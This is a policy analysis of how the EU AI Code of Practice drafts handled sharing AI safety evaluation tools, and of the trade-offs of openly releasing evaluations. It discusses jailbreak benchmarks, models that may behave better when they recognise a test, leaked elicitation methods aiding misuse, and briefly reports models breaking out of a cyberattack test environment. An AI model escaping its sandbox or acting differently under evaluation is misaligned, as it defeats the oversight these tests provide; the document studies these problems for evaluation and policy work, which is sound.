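Other parts of the draft gave companies reasons to share, or made sharing easier. Recital (d) to the section on systemic risk kept the first draft's encouragement to "share the load". Under the November version of the next recital, signatories would read the measures in the light of effective risk assessment and mitigation "when in doubt". The chairs removed those words in December, so that this reading always applied. The AI Office could have used both recitals to argue for a narrow reading of "where appropriate" in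 the clause on tools.

Measure 10.2 encouraged SMEs to concentrate on existing methods, such as open-source evaluations, while larger signatories would commit to "actively striving to also improve on publicly available methods". This arrangement depends on sharing, since SMEs can use only methods that somebody has released. But a company can improve on public methods without releasing the improvements, so the duty to share them would have had to come from Measure 10.8.

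A published method would also have raised the standard for other signatories. They had to use state-of-the-art evaluations, with a target of 80% for the evaluations of the highest risk tier in a Model Report. The state of the art included methods that others had documented well enough to reproduce, so if one company published a better way to run the cyberattack test, its rivals might have had to match it. That could encourage a company to publish if it wanted to pressure its competitors, but companies that preferred a lower standard would all have had a reason not to publish.

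Measure 10.3 came closer to requiring companies to hand over working tools. It required reproducibility, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The target was for 50% of the evaluations behind the highest risk tier to have been reproduced. It also required portability, meaning that other researchers can easily run the evaluation themselves. The target was for 25% of all evaluations in a Model Report to be "fully portable", or zero for SMEs.

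Suppose a large company's Model Report relies on 20 evaluations, 12 of them for the highest risk tier. Someone would need to have reproduced six of the 12, and five of the 20 would need to be fully portable. To reproduce the cyberattack result, another team would need the 40 networks, the scoring program, and the instructions and software the company used to elicit the model's abilities. Measure 10.8 did not ask companies to share that much with anyone.

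However, sharing with one trusted team would have been enough. The chairs suggested "secure release" of code and appropriate amounts of data, which a company could arrange with a single evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. They listed reproduction "by other parties" as one way to show reproducibility, but the target doesn't specify who has to do it, so a separate team inside the company might have been enough. The draft set no lower target for SMEs here, perhaps by oversight.

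Portability would have made evaluations easier to share, because one built on an open framework such as Inspect needs less cleanup before release. Developers could still have kept their evaluations private.

Measure 10.5 would have created demand for tools among a signatory's customers. Signatories that only license their models to other businesses or release them openly, without building products of their own, would have had to enforce licence terms requiring licensees to test the model inside a representative product. These tests would have had to be as rigorous as the signatory's own, taking the licensee's resources into account. The measure referred back to Measure 10.8 and provided that signatories "may" supply the necessary information and tooling. Although this was optional, a signatory that required rigorous tests from its licensees would have had a practical reason to help them carry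 out those tests.

### How binding the duty was

Readers at the time disagreed about how binding the measure was. Several providers, in their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, called it "mandatory sharing" and asked the chairs to remove it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, wrote in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the next draft, that the second draft had "explicitly encouraged" larger companies to share evaluations and related data.

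The providers and Hugging Face disagree partly because they were writing about different things. The providers were writing about tools and best practices. "Mandatory" is a fair description for best practices, at least for a company that had signed, but it is too strong for tools. Hugging Face was writing about evaluations and data, where even "encouraged" is too strong, because Measure 10.8 only permitted signatories to share data.

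A signatory that published a thorough guide to its methods but never tried to share a tool would have broken the measure. One that tried, found reasons against each release and recorded them would probably have complied. The AI Office would have had trouble telling these two companies apart without the targets, which would have let it ask any large signatory outside the open-source group to name its three tools and their recipients.

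The numbers could therefore have turned a promise of effort into something close to a quota. But the chairs labelled them "potential" indicators, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) described the draft's KPIs as "preliminary examples". The drafting plan says that KPIs track the measures, but it doesn't explain what would happen if a company missed one. The AI Office would probably have asked the company questions before any finding that it had broken the Code.

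Even a clear breach of Measure 10.8 would not necessarily have been a breach of the AI Act. The chairs presented the whole commitment on evidence as a way to fulfil Article 55, but that article does not mention sharing tools.

The draft went further than the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024, which let developers choose what to share. Under Measure 10.8, a large signatory would have had to make its best practices widely accessible and genuinely try to supply its competitors with tools. The chairs warned that they might not keep any of the draft, and gave participants until 15 January 2025 to comment.

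## How the duty was contested and removed, January to July 2025

The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the joint paper from several providers, objects most plainly to the duty to share tools, calling the sharing "mandatory". It is marked "confidential" and doesn't name the companies that endorsed it.

The paper is public because of German lobbying rules. Google Germany's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists the paper among six documents and shows that the company sent it to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport on 25 February 2025. Google was presumably one of the endorsers, but the entry doesn't identify the others or show who wrote the text.

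The February date also doesn't show when the chairs saw the paper. The providers addressed their requests to the chairs and the AI Office, who may have received them weeks earlier. Sending a copy to a national ministry still made sense because member states sit on the AI Board, which helps assess whether the Code is adequate.

### The providers' objection

The providers wrote one sentence about Measure 10.8, saying that it "goes beyond the AIA's scope and raises concerns over IP and competition" and that the chairs therefore had to remove it. They cited no article of the AI Act and didn't explain the concern about competition. They may have meant that a company would lose its lead by giving tools to rivals, or that exchanges between rivals could break competition law.

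They probably worried less about sharing tools than about giving outside evaluators access to a model's inner workings, a demand in the draft that they called "a red line". They wanted evaluators to work only through an API, the interface ordinary business customers use to send requests to a model. They also wanted to stop evaluators from publishing their results, and to decide for themselves what to report publicly.

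The providers were right to measure the draft against the text of the Act, but one of their own proposals asked for less than the Act requires. They argued that test results often contain trade secrets, and proposed replacing the description of all tests and results with "a general statement explaining any testing". Article 53 requires documentation of the testing process and the evaluation results.

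### Did the duty go beyond the Act?

The Act does not require providers to share their tools. Article 55 contains no such duty, and the recitals on systemic risk don't add one. Recital 110 describes the risks, and Recitals 111 to 113 concern how the Commission classifies models. Recital 115 covers serious incidents and cybersecurity.

Recital 114 comes closest to supporting the duty, because it calls on providers to cooperate with relevant actors along the AI value chain. That phrase fits a business that builds on a model much better than it fits a rival developer. Recital 116 says codes should focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating risk, and otherwise deals mostly with who should help write them.

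But a code can contain more than the Act spells out, because Article 56 sets only a minimum. Article 55 doesn't mention elicitation either, and a useful code has to cover it.

A better argument than the one in the providers' paper would have been that a measure on sharing tools imposes a different kind of obligation from a measure on elicitation. It makes a company help its rivals carry out their duty to evaluate their models, whereas a measure on elicitation tells the company how to carry out its own.

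The chairs could point out that Article 55 also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks at Union level, and that some of those risks may depend on how several companies' models behave together. If so, a rival's poor testing could increase the danger from a company's own model.

The scope objection is therefore correct about what the Act requires, but it doesn't show that the chairs had to delete Measure 10.8. The providers themselves asked the chairs to separate the measures that count towards legal compliance from extra ones that signatories "would be encouraged to take". The chairs could have moved Measure 10.8 into the second group, but the providers asked them to remove it.

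### Other submissions

Other industry papers focused less on sharing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper similar in style to the joint paper, repeats one of its complaints about trade secrets almost word for word. It opposes fixed shares of engineering time, six-monthly reports and broad access for outside evaluators, but does not object to Measure 10.8.

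CCIA Europe (2024), a trade association for technology companies, complained more generally that the draft would "jeopardise the trade secrets and confidential information of companies". This complaint could apply to evaluation tools, but also to much of the rest of the draft.

Concern about scope extended beyond companies. ACM Europe TPC, a policy committee of a professional association for computing, wanted the Code to cover only the development and release of models, not what happens when other businesses deploy them. Limiting the Code this way would not have affected the exchange of tools between developers.

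Not every submission called for developers to share less. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* pointed out that European start-ups, small companies and public institutions have little bargaining power and depend heavily on what providers, most of them foreign, choose to share.

### The third draft kept the duty

The chairs published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) on 11 March 2025. Participants had until 30 March to comment, and the final text was due in May (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

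Several changes matched requests in the joint paper. The chairs no longer required companies to gather safety information through licence terms, and they dropped the fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations. They also took large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. But they kept the measure on sharing, now numbered II.4.10, and strengthened it in some respects.

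Under the new text, large signatories "shall share tools and best practices" for state-of-the-art evaluation, whereas under the second draft they only had to strive to share tools. The new text expressly included elicitation and added downstream providers (businesses that build on a model) and academic institutions to the recipients, alongside other developers and external assessors.

However, the duty now applied only "when necessary to effectively assess or mitigate systemic risk" from the signatory's own models. The chairs explained that a model's risk can depend on its interactions with other AI models and systems, and called this "the basis upon which" signatories would share. This is essentially the reply to the scope objection described above, and it linked the measure more firmly to Article 55.

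That link is stronger for some risks than for others. If two companies' models both run as autonomous agents on the same corporate networks, a fault in one could set off a fault in the other, so each company has a safety reason to want the other to test well. The first company might then have to share the software that runs its cyberattack test. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is a harder case. A rival's model that gives dangerous advice is a serious problem, but it doesn't obviously make the first company's model more dangerous.

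The AI Office would have had to argue about necessity case by case, and it could no longer cite a numerical target. The chairs removed both of the measure's targets because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning a company could meet them without serving their purpose, and because they might create perverse incentives. Those criticisms were fair, since the targets ignored quality.

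The chairs replaced the targets with a modest reporting duty. Under Measure II.8.3, large signatories would use best efforts to record in the Model Report which tools, practices or data they had shared, and with whom, unless that was already public. An empty entry would have given the AI Office a reason to ask questions, though it would not have proved a breach.

The third draft also changed the exceptions. The second draft had let a signatory cite commercial secrecy or public security to withhold any kind of information, but in the third draft those grounds appear only in the paragraph on evaluation data. A company that wanted to keep a tool private would have had to argue that sharing it was unnecessary or would reduce the company's own capacity for safety work. It could also have limited who received the tool, because the draft allowed "secure sharing mechanisms" where wide release was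 unsuitable.

Until the AI Office or a body it endorsed organised the sharing, large signatories still had to organise it themselves, in ways that reached as many relevant actors as possible. The chairs gave releasing source code as an example. They dropped the condition that industry organisations used for sharing must be open to potential competitors. Smaller signatories only had to make their best efforts to use what the large ones shared.

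### Portability and reproducibility

The third draft also changed the standard for a rigorous evaluation. The second draft had required portability, so that other researchers could easily run a test. The chairs removed this requirement in Measure II.4.5, explaining that the reproducibility requirement and the duty to share in Measure II.4.10 already covered it.

The third draft kept the meaning of reproducibility but changed the suggested ways of showing it. The second draft had mentioned secure release without naming a recipient. Under the third, a signatory could securely release its code, documentation and appropriate amounts of test data to the AI Office. It could also cite a successful peer review, a reproduction by an independent third party, or its use of public tools and standards.

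Results reported to the AI Office still had to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. But the company did not have to publish them, so other scientists might never have had a chance to find mistakes in them.

The terms were better for outside evaluators. Signatories would use best efforts to give them past assessment results where a test required it, and evaluators would keep control over publishing their findings, within existing confidentiality agreements. A company's disclosure policy could delay publication of research done after a model's release by at most 30 days, unless publishing would significantly increase systemic risk. The chairs had clearly not accepted the providers' request to stop evaluators from publishing.

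By contrast, the third draft required less disclosure to the public. The second draft had required signatories to publish versions of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions where needed. The third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CAIDP, a civil-society group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft dramatically limited transparency.

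### Did the third draft discourage sharing?

Two days after the third draft came out, Hugging Face criticised Measure II.4.10 for discouraging the sharing of "evaluations and related research data". It called this a disappointing step back from the second draft.

In its paragraph on data, the second draft had allowed signatories to share test data and advised "additional caution" with some of it. Under the third, they "must not" share data with high proliferation risks, or data whose release could threaten scientific rigour. The second draft had also warned about "fully releasing" test sets that a company keeps private, and the third banned the release of "significant parts" of them. In the invented cyberattack test, a company could safely have published five of its 40 networks as samples under the second draft, but under the third it would have had to consider whether five was a significant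 part.

The chairs' note supports Hugging Face on this point. The chairs wrote that they had tried to be "very clear" that they did not require companies to share risk assessment data, and that sharing it was often disadvantageous.

But Hugging Face left out the first half of the measure, which required large companies to share tools and best practices. The third draft was firmer on tools than the second, though conditional. Hugging Face also contrasted the measure with a proposed recital in II.4.5 on the importance of sharing. The recital mentions releasing data to the AI Office, which would not have helped the researchers and small developers Hugging Face was concerned about.

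Hugging Face's underlying worry was about who could comply with the third draft, which required every signatory to assess four kinds of risk. It thought only cyberattacks were concrete enough to measure well. For the other three, it argued, a wealthy company could produce test results loosely related to the risk, while smaller developers depended on methods that the scientific community had worked out together. It also doubted the official expectation that the rules would affect only 5 to 15 companies, because small teams were increasingly building highly capable models. If it was right, more of the companies under the rules would have been unable to build their own tools, so an obligation to share them mattered more than if the chairs' figures were correct.

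The industry response was milder. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German register, asks for a long list of changes but raises no objection to Measure II.4.10. It says that model providers "can offer tools and best practices" to help others meet the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and proposes that the industry coordinate its work on multilingual evaluations. The paper treats both as voluntary, but it suggests that at least some companies did not see sharing as a threat.

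### What remained in July

The chairs called the March text the "penultimate draft", and the next official version was the final Code of 10 July 2025. The final Code has no measure on sharing tools and best practices. It also drops the matching entry in the Model Report, because the duty that entry referred to no longer existed.

The main remnant of the duty is Recital (e), in which signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure. The recital was weakened twice. In the first two drafts, signatories would "encourage each other" to share the work. In the March draft, they only recognised the advantages of doing so, "in particular where this is necessary" to deal with the risks of their own models. The final version by Samwald and colleagues omits that phrase and no longer lists best practices among the things to share.

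Recital (e) also says that cooperation "may involve" agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk, with proportionate protection for sensitive material. A company can cite this to support exchanging methods with another, but the recital does not require companies to explain a refusal.

The table compares the four versions.

| Version | Wording on tools | Strength | Recipients | Targets |
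|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "strive to make" widely accessible | An effort, with exceptions in specific cases | "Relevant actors in the AI ecosystem" | None |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "commit to also striving" to make available | An effort for tools, but a result for best practice | Other model providers and third-party evaluators | Guidance to 10 parties; 3 new tools, each for at least 5 recipients |
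| Third draft, March 2025 | "shall share" | A duty for large companies, where necessary to deal with their own models' risks | Other providers, downstream providers, external assessors and academic institutions | None |
| Final Code, July 2025 | "recognise the advantages" of sharing methods or infrastructure | No duty | None specified | None |

The wording on tools therefore became firmer until March and then disappeared. Anyone who compares only the second draft with the final text would miss this and might conclude that the chairs gave in as soon as providers objected.

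The chairs also dropped portability from the definition of rigour in March. One of their two reasons was that Measure II.4.10 would cover the same ground, but they later removed that measure too. In the final Code, a rigorous evaluation has internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that are informative about behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. The Code therefore has no provision calling for companies to make their tests easy for others to run.

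Reproducibility is still supposed to allow "other researchers and engineers" to validate and improve on results, but a company can demonstrate it by releasing materials securely to the AI Office alone. For the cyberattack test, a company could hand over the 40 networks, the scoring program and its elicitation techniques without letting any other developer or researcher see them. Article 78 would then require the AI Office to respect their confidentiality.

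This could give the regulator more than the second draft's sharing measure would have given anyone, since companies had strong reasons to withhold test data and elicitation methods from rivals. But the definition lists release to the AI Office as only one of several examples, and a company can choose another. The AI Office also needs staff who can rerun complicated tests. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that its existing employees constantly faced urgent deadlines.

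### Why the chairs removed it

The chairs gave reasons for the changes they made in March, including dropping the targets and portability, but published no reason for removing the duty itself. In their July statement, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the chapter as a whole, but do not discuss sharing tools. They also make requests to the Commission on matters such as staffing, whistleblowers and regular updates to the Code, but do not ask for a way for companies to exchange evaluation tools.

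The chairs most likely removed the sharing duty because of doubts about whether the AI Act covered it. They had already weakened the duty to publish safety documents in March "to better align with the AI Act", and they had deleted a documentation measure because the Act did not require it. They rewrote the sharing measure around interactions between models, apparently to bring it within the Act as well, and may have concluded, or been advised, that this did not work. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, welcomed the final Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the law.

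Pressure from providers probably contributed to the measure's removal, but the evidence is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. After providers asked for the removal, the chairs published a draft that granted several of their other requests but strengthened the wording on tools. The chairs removed the measure only after that draft, so if the joint paper persuaded them on this point, it did so late. Providers could also have repeated the objection in the workshops that the chairs held for them.

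The chairs may simply have wanted a shorter Code. They cut the safety commitments from 16 to 10 between March and July, and a measure that depended on case-by-case arguments about necessity would have been an obvious one to remove. Wanting a shorter Code would also help to explain why they did not keep the sharing of tools as something the Code only encourages. Legal scope cannot explain that, because the final Code encourages companies to do several things the Act does not require, such as publishing their model documentation.

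## The case for open release of evaluations, and the case against

Signatories of the final Code "recognise the advantages" of sharing evaluation methods, but each company can decide whether those advantages justify the effort. Open release means publishing evaluations or tools so that anyone may use, inspect and change them, which goes further than the duty in the earlier drafts.

Hugging Face argued for openness in its comments on all three drafts. A staff member's update to its list of policy papers (frimelle, in *Update EU policy responses*) dates the comments on the second draft to January 2025, when Measure 10.8 still had its numerical targets. Its posts on the first and third drafts, from December 2024 and March 2025, give its reasoning. As a hosting platform, the company would gain from more sharing, but most of its arguments don't depend on that.

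### What open release could achieve

The simplest argument is that sharing avoids duplicated work. In December 2024 Hugging Face wrote that collaborating on risk would cover more cases at lower cost and could reach solutions faster than in-house development. It said the first draft's provisions on sharing tools and results were among those that should come before any official list of risks. Brundage wanted the Code to encourage companies to pool other safety work too, such as advanced security research and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between AI safety institutes, suggests that government testers could also avoid repeating each other's work by exchanging research, even if it is unpolished.

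Open release would also let outsiders reproduce results, which they can rarely do now. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of how much developers disclose, found that four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before releasing their models and reported the results at release. Only IBM had released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

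Published reports often leave out how hard the testers tried. For *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), two outside coders applied a checklist, fixed in advance, to 41 documents, of which 21 were released by seven organisations and 20 were research papers on evaluation. Only 13% of the documents reported the elicitation budget, meaning how much effort went into drawing out the model's capabilities. This figure is rough because the coders often disagreed, mostly about when a checklist item applied. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if the true figure were much higher, most readers would be unable to tell a careful test from a careless one.

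Shared tools could make scores comparable across developers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how differently existing tests score jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. HarmBench uses specialised classifiers and counts each attack as a success or a failure. JailbreakBench has a language model judge whether the response is safe. StrongREJECT also considers how specific and convincing the response is, because a model can answer without giving a criminal any useful information. The same vague answer could therefore count as a successful attack on one test and close to a failure on another.

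The prompts and scoring tools for the most widely used jailbreak tests are already public, but the results still aren't comparable. Open release lets developers use the same test but doesn't give them a reason to. A regulator or standards body could do more for comparability by naming a common test than by requiring every company to publish its own.

The benefit to small developers is clearer. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, most people who can run expert evaluations at scale work for AI labs. Companies that build applications on the labs' models may be unable to run such tests and may just trust that the models are safe. The first draft required providers to describe their testing procedures only to the AI Office. In its comments, CDT Europe, a civil-society organisation in Brussels, asked that businesses building on the models receive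 the descriptions too.

In March 2025 Hugging Face added that, in its experience, collaboration could make the cost of assessing cyberattack risks manageable for small developers. That is more plausible for benchmarks than for red-teaming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes benchmarks as quick and cheap but imprecise, and red-teaming as requiring a lot of skilled labour. It recommends running open benchmarks first, then red-teaming the models whose scores suggest dangerous abilities. A small company could use a larger one's benchmarks, but it would still have to find and pay red-teamers.

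Outsiders can correct a weak test only if they can see how it works. Hugging Face objected in December 2024 that a few developers were choosing, framing and measuring the most prominent risks without external scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that mistakes in these tests can have serious consequences, because companies and governments partly rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. It adds that benchmarks vary widely in quality and that their validity can be hard to judge.

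### Who pays and who benefits

In an invented example, ten developers each spend €1 million building the same evaluation, for a total of €10 million. If one developer instead shares its version and the other nine adapt it for €100,000 each, the total falls to €1.9 million, saving the group €8.1 million, or 81%.

A developer pays €1 million for its evaluation whether or not it shares it, while sharing saves each of its nine rivals €900,000. If the developer also has to spend €100,000 on cleaning up the code and answering questions, sharing leaves it worse off, even though the group still saves €8 million after that expense. A company can therefore decide not to share even if it agrees that sharing is good for the industry.

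Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put a related problem into a formal model. Let *B* be the validity of a benchmark, *V(B)* its value to society, *I* the amount invested in it and *C(I)* the cost. Society does best when investment continues until the last euro produces just enough value to cover its cost:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer receives only a fraction of the value, α, which is less than 1. It stops when its own share no longer covers the cost:

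α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The producer stops investing sooner, so the benchmark is worse than it should be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending another €1 million to improve a shared test would be worth €300,000 to each of the ten developers. The group would gain €3 million, but no single developer would pay €1 million for a benefit of €300,000. The model assumes that α is less than 1 but doesn't estimate it, so it can't show how large the shortfall is in practice.

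A duty to share would secure the €8.1 million in the first example, but it could encourage free-riding. Each developer would have a reason to wait for its rivals' evaluations. If all ten wait, the evaluation will be late or rushed, because Article 55 still requires each of them to evaluate its model.

This objection is much weaker when developers need many evaluations and each has to contribute some. Suppose the ten developers need ten different evaluations, at the same prices as before. Working alone, each spends €10 million. If each builds one, shares it and adapts the other nine, each spends €1.9 million. Every developer that shares is better off provided the others share too, and a duty could assure them of that. The second draft's target for sharing new tools would have worked roughly like this, except that it did not take quality into account.

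Developers could also split the €1.9 million and pay €190,000 each, if competition law allowed it. Or a public body could pay, as the British government did for Inspect. Esposito and Zhang favour sustained public or quasi-public funding.

All these savings depend on the cost of adapting the shared evaluation. If it works only with its developer's internal systems and costs each rival €800,000 to adapt, the group saves just €1.8 million. The portability requirement that the chairs dropped in March 2025 would have helped keep that cost down.

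### Test sets that leak

The most common objection to publishing a test is that later models will be trained on it. The effect depends on what the test measures. A model trained on the solutions to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, but one trained to refuse the exact prompts in a jailbreak test will look safer than it is. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can also optimise a model against a published scoring tool, which raises its score without making it more robust.

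Models that can search the web may find the answers during a test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six public sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. These aren't safety tests, but the same could happen with any test whose answers are online. The researchers ran a search agent called Tongyi Deep Research, recorded the pages it visited, and used a second model to check whether each page gave away the answer. On one set, the checker caught 83.3% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms.

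On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent came across the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or about 24%. In the largest group of these cases, it answered 97.5% correctly, compared with 84.4% when its searches returned suspicious websites but it found neither the question nor the answer on them. On MedXpertQA, a newer set, it came across the answers to 23 of 2,450 questions, or about 1%.

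Wang and colleagues also report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that is weaker. The figure matches a gap on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The agent answered 24.8% of all the questions correctly (37 of 149), and 20.8% of those for which its searches returned no suspicious websites (16 of 77). With so few correct answers, a few lucky guesses would change the result. The comparison also assumes that the questions with suspicious websites were as hard as the rest. That may well be wrong, because on MedQA and MedMCQA the agent did worse on the questions with suspicious websites.

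The usual remedy for leaks is to keep the test secret. Angulo and colleagues argue that secrecy addresses only one of five ways a score can be contaminated. The table applies their categories to the invented cyberattack test.

| Type | What would happen in the cyberattack test | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The 40 networks or their solutions get into the training data | Keep the test out of circulation |
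| Derivative | The model trains on the public security reports from which the testers took the weaknesses | Check where test material comes from, and combine several sources |
| Temporal | The test asks the model to discover a flaw that somebody published before its training ended | Use problems that were still unsolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The networks are new but closely resemble common training exercises | Vary the networks and compare the scores |
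| Acquired | During the test, the model finds the solutions on the test machine or online | Remove the answers, isolate the test and read the logs |

Even direct leaks can be hard to detect. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model matched GPT-4's score after training on reworded test questions, which filters that look for matching text failed to catch. Isolation can also fail. During a cyberattack evaluation in July 2026, models broke out of their test environment.

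These findings weaken both the case for secrecy and the case for openness. A company that keeps its questions private can still report an inflated score, and outsiders are less likely to notice. For search agents, Wang and colleagues recommend isolating the test environment and restricting access to the questions, but also keeping open records of what the agent searched for and read. Publishing those records after a private test would let others look for leaks, as long as somebody removed the questions first.

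### Tests that teach misuse

Criminals could use a published test to measure their progress, in addition to training on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a numerical measure of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to build a system with that capability. A criminal group training a hacking model could test it on the 40 networks after every round of training and keep whatever changes raised the score. The same paper warns of benchmark-chasing, in which a difficult test spurs developers to improve their results on it.

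Elicitation methods carry a more direct risk because they work on models that already exist. If leaked, they could help malicious users draw out the abilities that testers wanted to warn about. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* places detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area" for this reason, even for exchanges between friendly governments.

One reply is that the danger was exaggerated. CDT Europe wrote in its comments on the first draft that there was little clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model adds little to a risk, a test of that model probably adds little too. But CDT Europe made this judgement about the models of late 2024. Models have become far more capable since, and the reply becomes weaker as they improve.

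A better reply is to look at what a particular release contains. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether the information documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. A program that sends questions to a model and records the answers is of almost no use to an attacker, whereas a set of working jailbreak prompts is very useful, especially against open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. The misuse objection is therefore a good reason to withhold some questions and elicitation methods, but not the rest of the release.

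### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Angulo and colleagues leave this "evaluation awareness" out of their five types because it involves no knowledge of the answers, but they think it threatens the meaning of a score in a similar way. Publishing a test could make the problem worse by putting its typical wording and layout into the training data of later models.

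In a study from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models. They then rewrote the requests with known jailbreak techniques and tried again. Across the 11 attacks they counted, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points on average.

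But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what they asked for. Maple and colleagues also consider other explanations, including that the models misunderstood the rewritten requests or that the automated judge made mistakes. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

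If the models did recognise the jailbreaks, MLCommons did not prevent this by keeping its prompts private. The techniques came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer could have trained its model on them. Testers could check for this by sending harmless requests in the form of a jailbreak and seeing whether the model refuses those too. They could also vary the style of their tests more. Publishing the tests might help, because outsiders could point out features that let a model recognise them.

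### Trade secrets

The providers' *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* cites trade secrets as one of its objections. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers a less flattering explanation for companies' reluctance to publish: good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to liability and lawsuits. A company can use a trade-secret exemption to protect itself from critics as well as competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it has.

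Some of these secrets have real commercial value, such as elicitation methods that also improve a company's coding assistant. A scoring program, or the fact that the testers made ten attempts per network, seems less likely to have much.

A company can disclose how much effort it put into elicitation without revealing its methods. Angulo and colleagues propose that each published score come with a short form covering the elicitation budget, the controls against contamination, how results differ between parts of the test, and whether the testers have regenerated the questions. The form accepts "unknown" as an answer, so a company doesn't have to claim more certainty than it has. A reader could use the form to understand why one tester got 4 out of 40 and another got 12, but a rival couldn't use it to copy the better tester's methods.

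### A shared tool can spread a shared error

If ten developers use one tool, a mistake in it affects all ten. MLCommons found that its automated judge tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, and it left a twelfth attack out of its figures because the judge couldn't handle it properly.

A judge that wrongly flags even a small share of safe answers can greatly inflate a low rate of unsafe ones. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests, and a judge catches all of these but also flags 8% of the safe answers. The measured rate is 5% plus 8% of the remaining 95%, or 12.6%, more than twice the true rate. If every developer used the same judge, their models might still be ranked correctly, but they would all appear more dangerous than they are.

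Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. If a shared hacking test had a bug that cut models off after a few commands, it could make ten dangerous models look harmless. Ten separately built tests would be unlikely to have the same bug, so some of the duplicated work in the cost example is a useful check.

On the other hand, private tools may each contain different bugs that no outsider will find. MLCommons measured its judge's errors by comparing its judgments with those of human raters, and it published the error rates so that readers could allow for them. The safest arrangement is probably a shared, open tool for routine comparison and at least one independent test for important decisions. The third draft of the Code would have made this hard for small companies, which would have had to use their best efforts to adopt what large companies shared and would have been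 the least able to check it.

### Partial forms of release

Most arguments for openness concern methods, scoring and software, while concerns about leaks and misuse mainly apply to the questions and answers. Esposito and Zhang similarly argue that openness about procedures makes a benchmark more valid, while openness about its questions reduces its validity, and they recommend protecting questions still in use. A company can therefore get many of the benefits of sharing without releasing everything.

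| Form of release | What outsiders gain | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the software but not the questions | They can inspect the method and run it with their own questions | They can't reproduce the original score, and some software is itself dangerous |
| Publishing a practice set and holding out the official test | They can prepare for the test and see what it is like | Somebody has to guard the official test, and secrecy stops only direct leaks |
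| Giving vetted parties access | A few experts can check everything | Everyone else has to trust those experts, and small developers may not qualify |
| Delaying release | Everyone eventually gets the full test | The test may be out of date, or still dangerous |

MLCommons uses several of these forms. AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private official test. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons published its classification of attacks, its scoring rubric, its judge's error rates and overall grades for each system, but withheld the prompts and the code. Publishing the code alone would still have been unsafe, because it turns ordinary requests into jailbreaks.

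When a model is closed, testers usually run a held-out test by sending the private questions to the provider's servers, where the provider could record them. Contracts can forbid recording, but testers have little means of checking whether the provider complies.

Access for vetted parties is the most flexible option, because the owner of a test can vary what each person sees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes levels of access to information about safeguards. At the lowest level, a company gives outside evaluators a general list of its safety measures. At the highest, it may share the exact thresholds of its filters and the data it used for safety training. Evaluators can then design much more precise tests, but a leak would do more damage.

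MLCommons reserves its full records for authorised auditors and researchers. Reviews so far include one in which a member organisation examined the code that carries out the attacks. That is better than no review, but a member is less independent than an outsider with no stake in the benchmark. Collecting sensitive material in one place can also attract thieves. Brundage warned that if the AI Office stored forecasts of companies' future capabilities insecurely, they would help hackers decide whom to attack. A central library of private tests could have the same problem.

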